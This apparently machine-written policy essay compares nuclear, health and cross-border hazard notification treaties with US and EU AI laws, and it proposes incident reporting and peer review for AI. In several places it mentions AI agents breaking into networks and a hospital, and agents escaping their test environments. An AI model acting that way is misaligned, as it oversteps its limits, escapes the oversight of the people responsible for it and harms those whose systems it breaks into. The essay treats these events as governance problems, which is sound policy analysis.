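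Governments still have a strong reason not to report health risks. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that reports a dangerous capability before its competitors do similarly risks losing customers. Keeping reports confidential at first helps only if the recipients also refrain from punishing whoever sent them.

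### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a Swedish nuclear plant raised the first alarm abroad, after its staff had initially suspected a leak at their own plant. Hugging Face was in a comparable position in July 2026, when it could tell that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect radiological safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must then supply the information others need to protect themselves, including the time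 and place of the accident, its probable cause, the weather, radiation measurements and how it expects the release to develop.

Recipients may use this information freely unless the state gives it in confidence. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety imposes duties that apply even when there has been no accident. Each party with civil nuclear plants must assess the safety of those plants before construction, before operation and throughout their lives. At least every three years, the parties meet to review one another's reports on how they are carrying out the treaty. Officials from other countries read each report in advance, send written questions and discuss the answers in small groups. The discussions are confidential, but the parties publish a summary.

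The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no fines. It relies on governments being embarrassed to explain a weak regulator to a room of experts, and parties have resisted attempts to make it stricter. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed an amendment on preventing and limiting large releases of radiation, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Still, regulators learn from questions that only another regulator would think to ask, and no government has to accept a foreign judge.

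### Hazards near a border

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts rules for the UN, completed its articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and lawyers use them as evidence of what the law requires. They cover lawful activities whose "physical consequences" create a risk of significant harm in another state, including a low probability of disaster.

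A government must not let such an activity start without its authorisation, and must base its decision on an assessment. If the assessment shows a risk to another country, the government must send that country the relevant technical information and wait up to six months for a reply before it decides. The two governments then consult on how to reduce the risk. In an emergency, the government must warn the other country without delay.

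The commission also said that states must give people likely to be harmed relevant information about the activity, its risks and the possible damage, and find out their views. These people may live across the border and have no vote on the activity. American AI laws make information available to everyone but give nobody a comparable right to be consulted.

A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property, but it must still cooperate in good faith and give the other state as much information as it can. This is better than a bare exemption because the government has to look for a version it can share, such as a test result without the method of attack.

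### The regimes side by side

| | Law of the sea, Articles 204–206 | Health Regulations | Nuclear conventions | 2001 articles | US state AI laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the duty** | States | States | States | States | Developers | Developers |
| **Trigger** | Reasonable grounds to expect serious harm to the sea; constant watch on permitted activities | Two yeses out of four, or a listed disease | 1986: a release that may matter abroad. 1994: a regular date | Risk of significant physical harm across a border | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident; set intervals | Systemic risk; serious incident; material change |
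| **Standard of effort** | As far as practicable | Notice within 24 hours of assessment | 1986: immediate notice. 1994: appropriate steps | All appropriate measures | Mostly what the developer's framework promises | State-of-the-art evaluation |
| **Recipient** | The public or an international organisation | WHO | 1986: affected states and the IAEA. 1994: other parties | States and people likely to suffer harm | State offices and the public | AI Office; the public in part |
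| **Publicity** | Publication, or access for all states | Limited until set conditions hold | 1986: free use unless given in confidence. 1994: public summary | Information for the people at risk | Frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries where necessary |
| **Exceptions** | Essential security interests | Protection of personal data | 1986: weapons accidents. 1994: military plants | National security, industrial secrets, intellectual property | Trade secrets, security and public safety | Commercial secrets; details that weaken safeguards |
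| **Judge** | International court or tribunal | Arbitrators, if both sides agree | 1986: arbitrators or the ICJ, unless a state opts out. 1994: other parties | Fact-finding commission | Attorney general and courts; outside auditor in Illinois | Commission and EU courts |
| **Consequence** | Finding of breach, sometimes orders or compensation | Mostly criticism | 1986: possible finding of breach. 1994: peer pressure | None of their own | Fines of up to $1 million to $3 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrictions on the model |

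The international rules have stronger requirements to warn anyone who may be harmed, but the AI laws have stronger penalties, because a legislature can fine a company and nobody can easily fine a state. None of these regimes gives outsiders an automatic right to inspect the evidence. The lack of such a right was also the main weakness in the South China Sea case.

### From a state's duty to a company's

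Treaties of this kind bind governments, while an AI law binds the company that trained the model. The link between them is due diligence, which in international law means making the effort a responsible state would make to prevent harm, without having to guarantee success.

A duty between countries can lead to a monitoring duty for a company, as it did in a 1941 arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, had damaged farms and forests in the United States. The tribunal held Canada responsible because no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another. It also required the smelter to run sulphur dioxide recorders and limit its emissions according to the weather.

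Later decisions describe in more general terms what a government must do. Tanaka (2025), in *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus*, quotes the ICJ's pulp mills judgment, which requires a state to adopt rules, enforce them vigilantly and control "public and private operators", including by monitoring them. ITLOS said in 2024 that a state needs a national system with "legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism". If a duty like this covered AI, a government would need a law requiring Larkfield to test and report, and an office that read the reports.

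The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety also links the duties of companies and states by giving the company that holds the licence the main responsibility for safety and requiring the state to ensure that the company fulfils it.

Due diligence also requires more effort as knowledge grows. Tanaka cites a 2011 opinion in which ITLOS said that measures once considered diligent may cease to be so in light of new science. He argues that a state whose activities caused serious damage would struggle to claim diligence if it had ignored the best available techniques. A government that accepted question sets as proof of safety in 2024 might not be diligent if it still accepted them in 2027, after agents had broken out of their test environments. Nobody can say in advance exactly what the standard requires, and Tanaka counts this ambiguity among its limitations.

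Even in a federal country, international law holds the national government responsible for the whole country, so California's AI law would count as conduct by the United States. If a duty of diligence applies to AI, the Justice Department's campaign against state AI laws could remove part of the evidence that the United States is meeting that duty.

A more awkward problem is that a state's responsibility can depend on what it knew. In 1946 two British warships hit mines off the coast of Albania. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned them. The court said that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory against the rights of other states. A government that doesn't require developers to report might therefore claim that it never knew of a risk. This could give governments a reason not to require reports, much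 as firms have an incentive not to test. The answer is probably the one Blitza gives for the sea convention, that a state may not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of harm it could have foreseen.

Governments also disagree about whether this duty binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. France and Germany have said that it does, but Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule. Governments would probably disagree about whether the duty covers harm to Heron's victims.

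### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have an obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. The paper accepts that scientists have not agreed on the probability, but says there is general agreement that it is not zero. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay could lead to irreversible harm. The paper considers this a general principle of international law that helps define what the right to life requires, and concludes that states must regulate AI before the harm occurs.

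Parts of this argument have good support. Courts read duties to protect human rights as duties to legislate. In April 2024, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older women by failing to adopt an adequate framework against climate change. The 2001 articles also expressly cover low-probability disasters, and it would be odd to require a state to assess the risk from a chemical plant but let it ignore a risk to everyone alive.

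The precautionary principle provides weaker support. Tanaka reports that ITLOS required states to take a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases under the sea convention, but that it did not examine whether customary law requires such an approach in general. (Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law.) The argument by Druzin and colleagues depends on the principle applying outside any environmental treaty, which many governments would deny.

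The uncertainty about AI also differs from the uncertainty about climate change. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate the effect of another billion tonnes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that experts still dispute the likelihood, causes and timing of catastrophic AI harm. A non-zero probability of catastrophe cannot establish a duty by itself, because almost every new technology has a non-zero chance of causing a disaster. The argument for a duty is more persuasive for harms that evaluations have begun to demonstrate. A government that has seen a model take over simulated company networks has reasonable grounds to worry about real ones, even if it is unsure about the risk of extinction.

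If a court accepted that a state must regulate, it would have to decide how much regulation is enough without an agreed measure. Scientists know how to calculate a carbon budget, so the European court could criticise Switzerland for failing to set one. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes AI evaluations as an immature science, and cites a warning from Britain's AI institute that they can't yet certify a system as safe. Experts disagree even on the simpler question of which models to cover. The treaty proposals the paper reviews put the first threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

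This objection defeats a claim that international law requires any particular test, but it is weaker against a claim that a state must have some system for finding out what its developers' models can do. The pulp mills judgment let each state decide the content of an assessment but still required states to carry one out.

An existing treaty might fill the gap, since treaties can cover dangers that their drafters did not foresee. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) never mentions climate change, but BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that its tribunal, ITLOS, used outside rules such as the Paris Agreement to clarify what the convention requires. IISD's *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change* adds that the convention's duties to monitor, publish and assess now extend to greenhouse gas emissions.

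These international duties apply only within their own subjects, however. The sea convention covers greenhouse gases because they pollute the sea. If Larkfield planned to let Heron run an offshore oil terminal, Article 206 might well require the coastal state to assess the plan, but it would not cover Heron's break-in at a hospital. The Health Regulations apply whatever the origin of a disease, so they would cover an outbreak that a criminal caused with Heron's help. They probably would not cover the discovery that Heron could help a criminal cause one. The 2001 articles require "physical consequences", and a lawyer could dispute whether damage that begins with a stolen password meets that requirement.

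The United States, which has the most leading developers, has also never joined the sea convention. This matters less because customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICJ treats the duty to assess serious cross-border risks as customary law, and in July 2025 it advised that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to every state. The United States itself won the Canadian smelter case. However, the advisory opinions, including the one on the sea, are influential but not legally binding, as WFW's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024) points out.

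Finding a court that could hear the claim is harder. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so a state suing either of them would need another treaty that gave a court jurisdiction. The main global treaty on the right to life doesn't help much, since China has signed but not ratified it. Tran adds the problem of which state to sue. If a firm in Southeast Asia built a medical chatbot on an open American model and its bad advice injured patients in several countries, each government could say that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

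Druzin and colleagues therefore seem to overstate present law, at least for extinction. A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that a state that hosts a frontier developer, and has evidence that a model could cause serious physical harm abroad, should have some means of assessing the danger and warning the countries exposed to it. Existing law supports this claim by analogy, but it doesn't specify thresholds, deadlines or published system cards.

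### What governments have agreed about AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its framework convention requires governments to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their measures must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done.

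The convention requires much less of the private sector. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the convention's obligations or take other measures that serve the same purpose. The convention exempts activities that protect national security and leaves out national defence. It sets no deadline for reporting incidents and no duty to warn another country about a dangerous model.

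The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige a government to report. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not entered into force at the start of 2026.

The G7's framework is already in use, but it is voluntary, and the reports come from companies rather than governments. It grew out of the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how developers evaluate risks, secure their models and manage incidents. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD publishes the answers.

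Any country can read the companies' answers, which is an advantage over a confidential report to Brussels. But the companies describe their own practices and face no penalty for answering vaguely or not at all. The framework could become more useful if governments used the answers as a starting point for questions, as they do in the nuclear reviews.

The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

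A channel gives officials someone to call if American agents appear in a Chinese network, or the reverse, which could prevent a test that went wrong from looking like an attack. But a channel alone does not oblige either side to call. The early nuclear convention is useful here because it also specifies which events require notice and what the notice must contain.

### A decision test for AI incidents

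Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (2026), propose an eight-step test for such events, which somewhat resembles the health ministry's four questions. An official first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that the incident is in scope, which excludes military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to the international level before anyone has confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.

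For other incidents, the official checks whether the event is part of a pattern and rates the severity of the harm on a five-level scale. An incident below the severity threshold can still qualify if countries must work together to contain it, or if it does irreversible harm beyond the country where it began. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries may share.

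The immediate triggers are the best part of the proposal. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer will probably never see what the thief does with them, so a rule that requires confirmed harm will produce a report only after the damage. Under the proposal, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would have counted as a loss of control as soon as the company recognised it.

Developers also can't be the only source of information about risks. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. An international body for AI would need a power like the WHO's to consider unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

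The test deals with incidents, so it would not cover Heron's new skill if Larkfield discovered it before anybody misused it. The 2001 articles offer a better model for capabilities. The American government would assess whether the finding endangered other countries and send them enough information to protect themselves. Six months for a reply would be far too long for software, where a few days might be reasonable. The government could withhold the prompts for security reasons, but its duty to share what it can would still require it to name the products that hospitals should disconnect.

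Some proposals go much further. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty requiring audits of every model above a computing threshold and of its developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give the network more power over companies than the IAEA has over civil reactors. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any sign of accepting such a treaty.

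Nuclear-style peer review is more attainable. Governments with frontier developers could write a report each year on what their laws require, what incidents they received and how they checked the developers' claims, then answer written questions from the others. A year is a long time in AI, so they would also need the 24-hour notices. A few willing countries could begin both the reports and the notices without a court. The nuclear conventions leave out military plants and make notice of weapons accidents optional, so the AI arrangements would probably exclude military models, which may be the ones other governments most want to know about.
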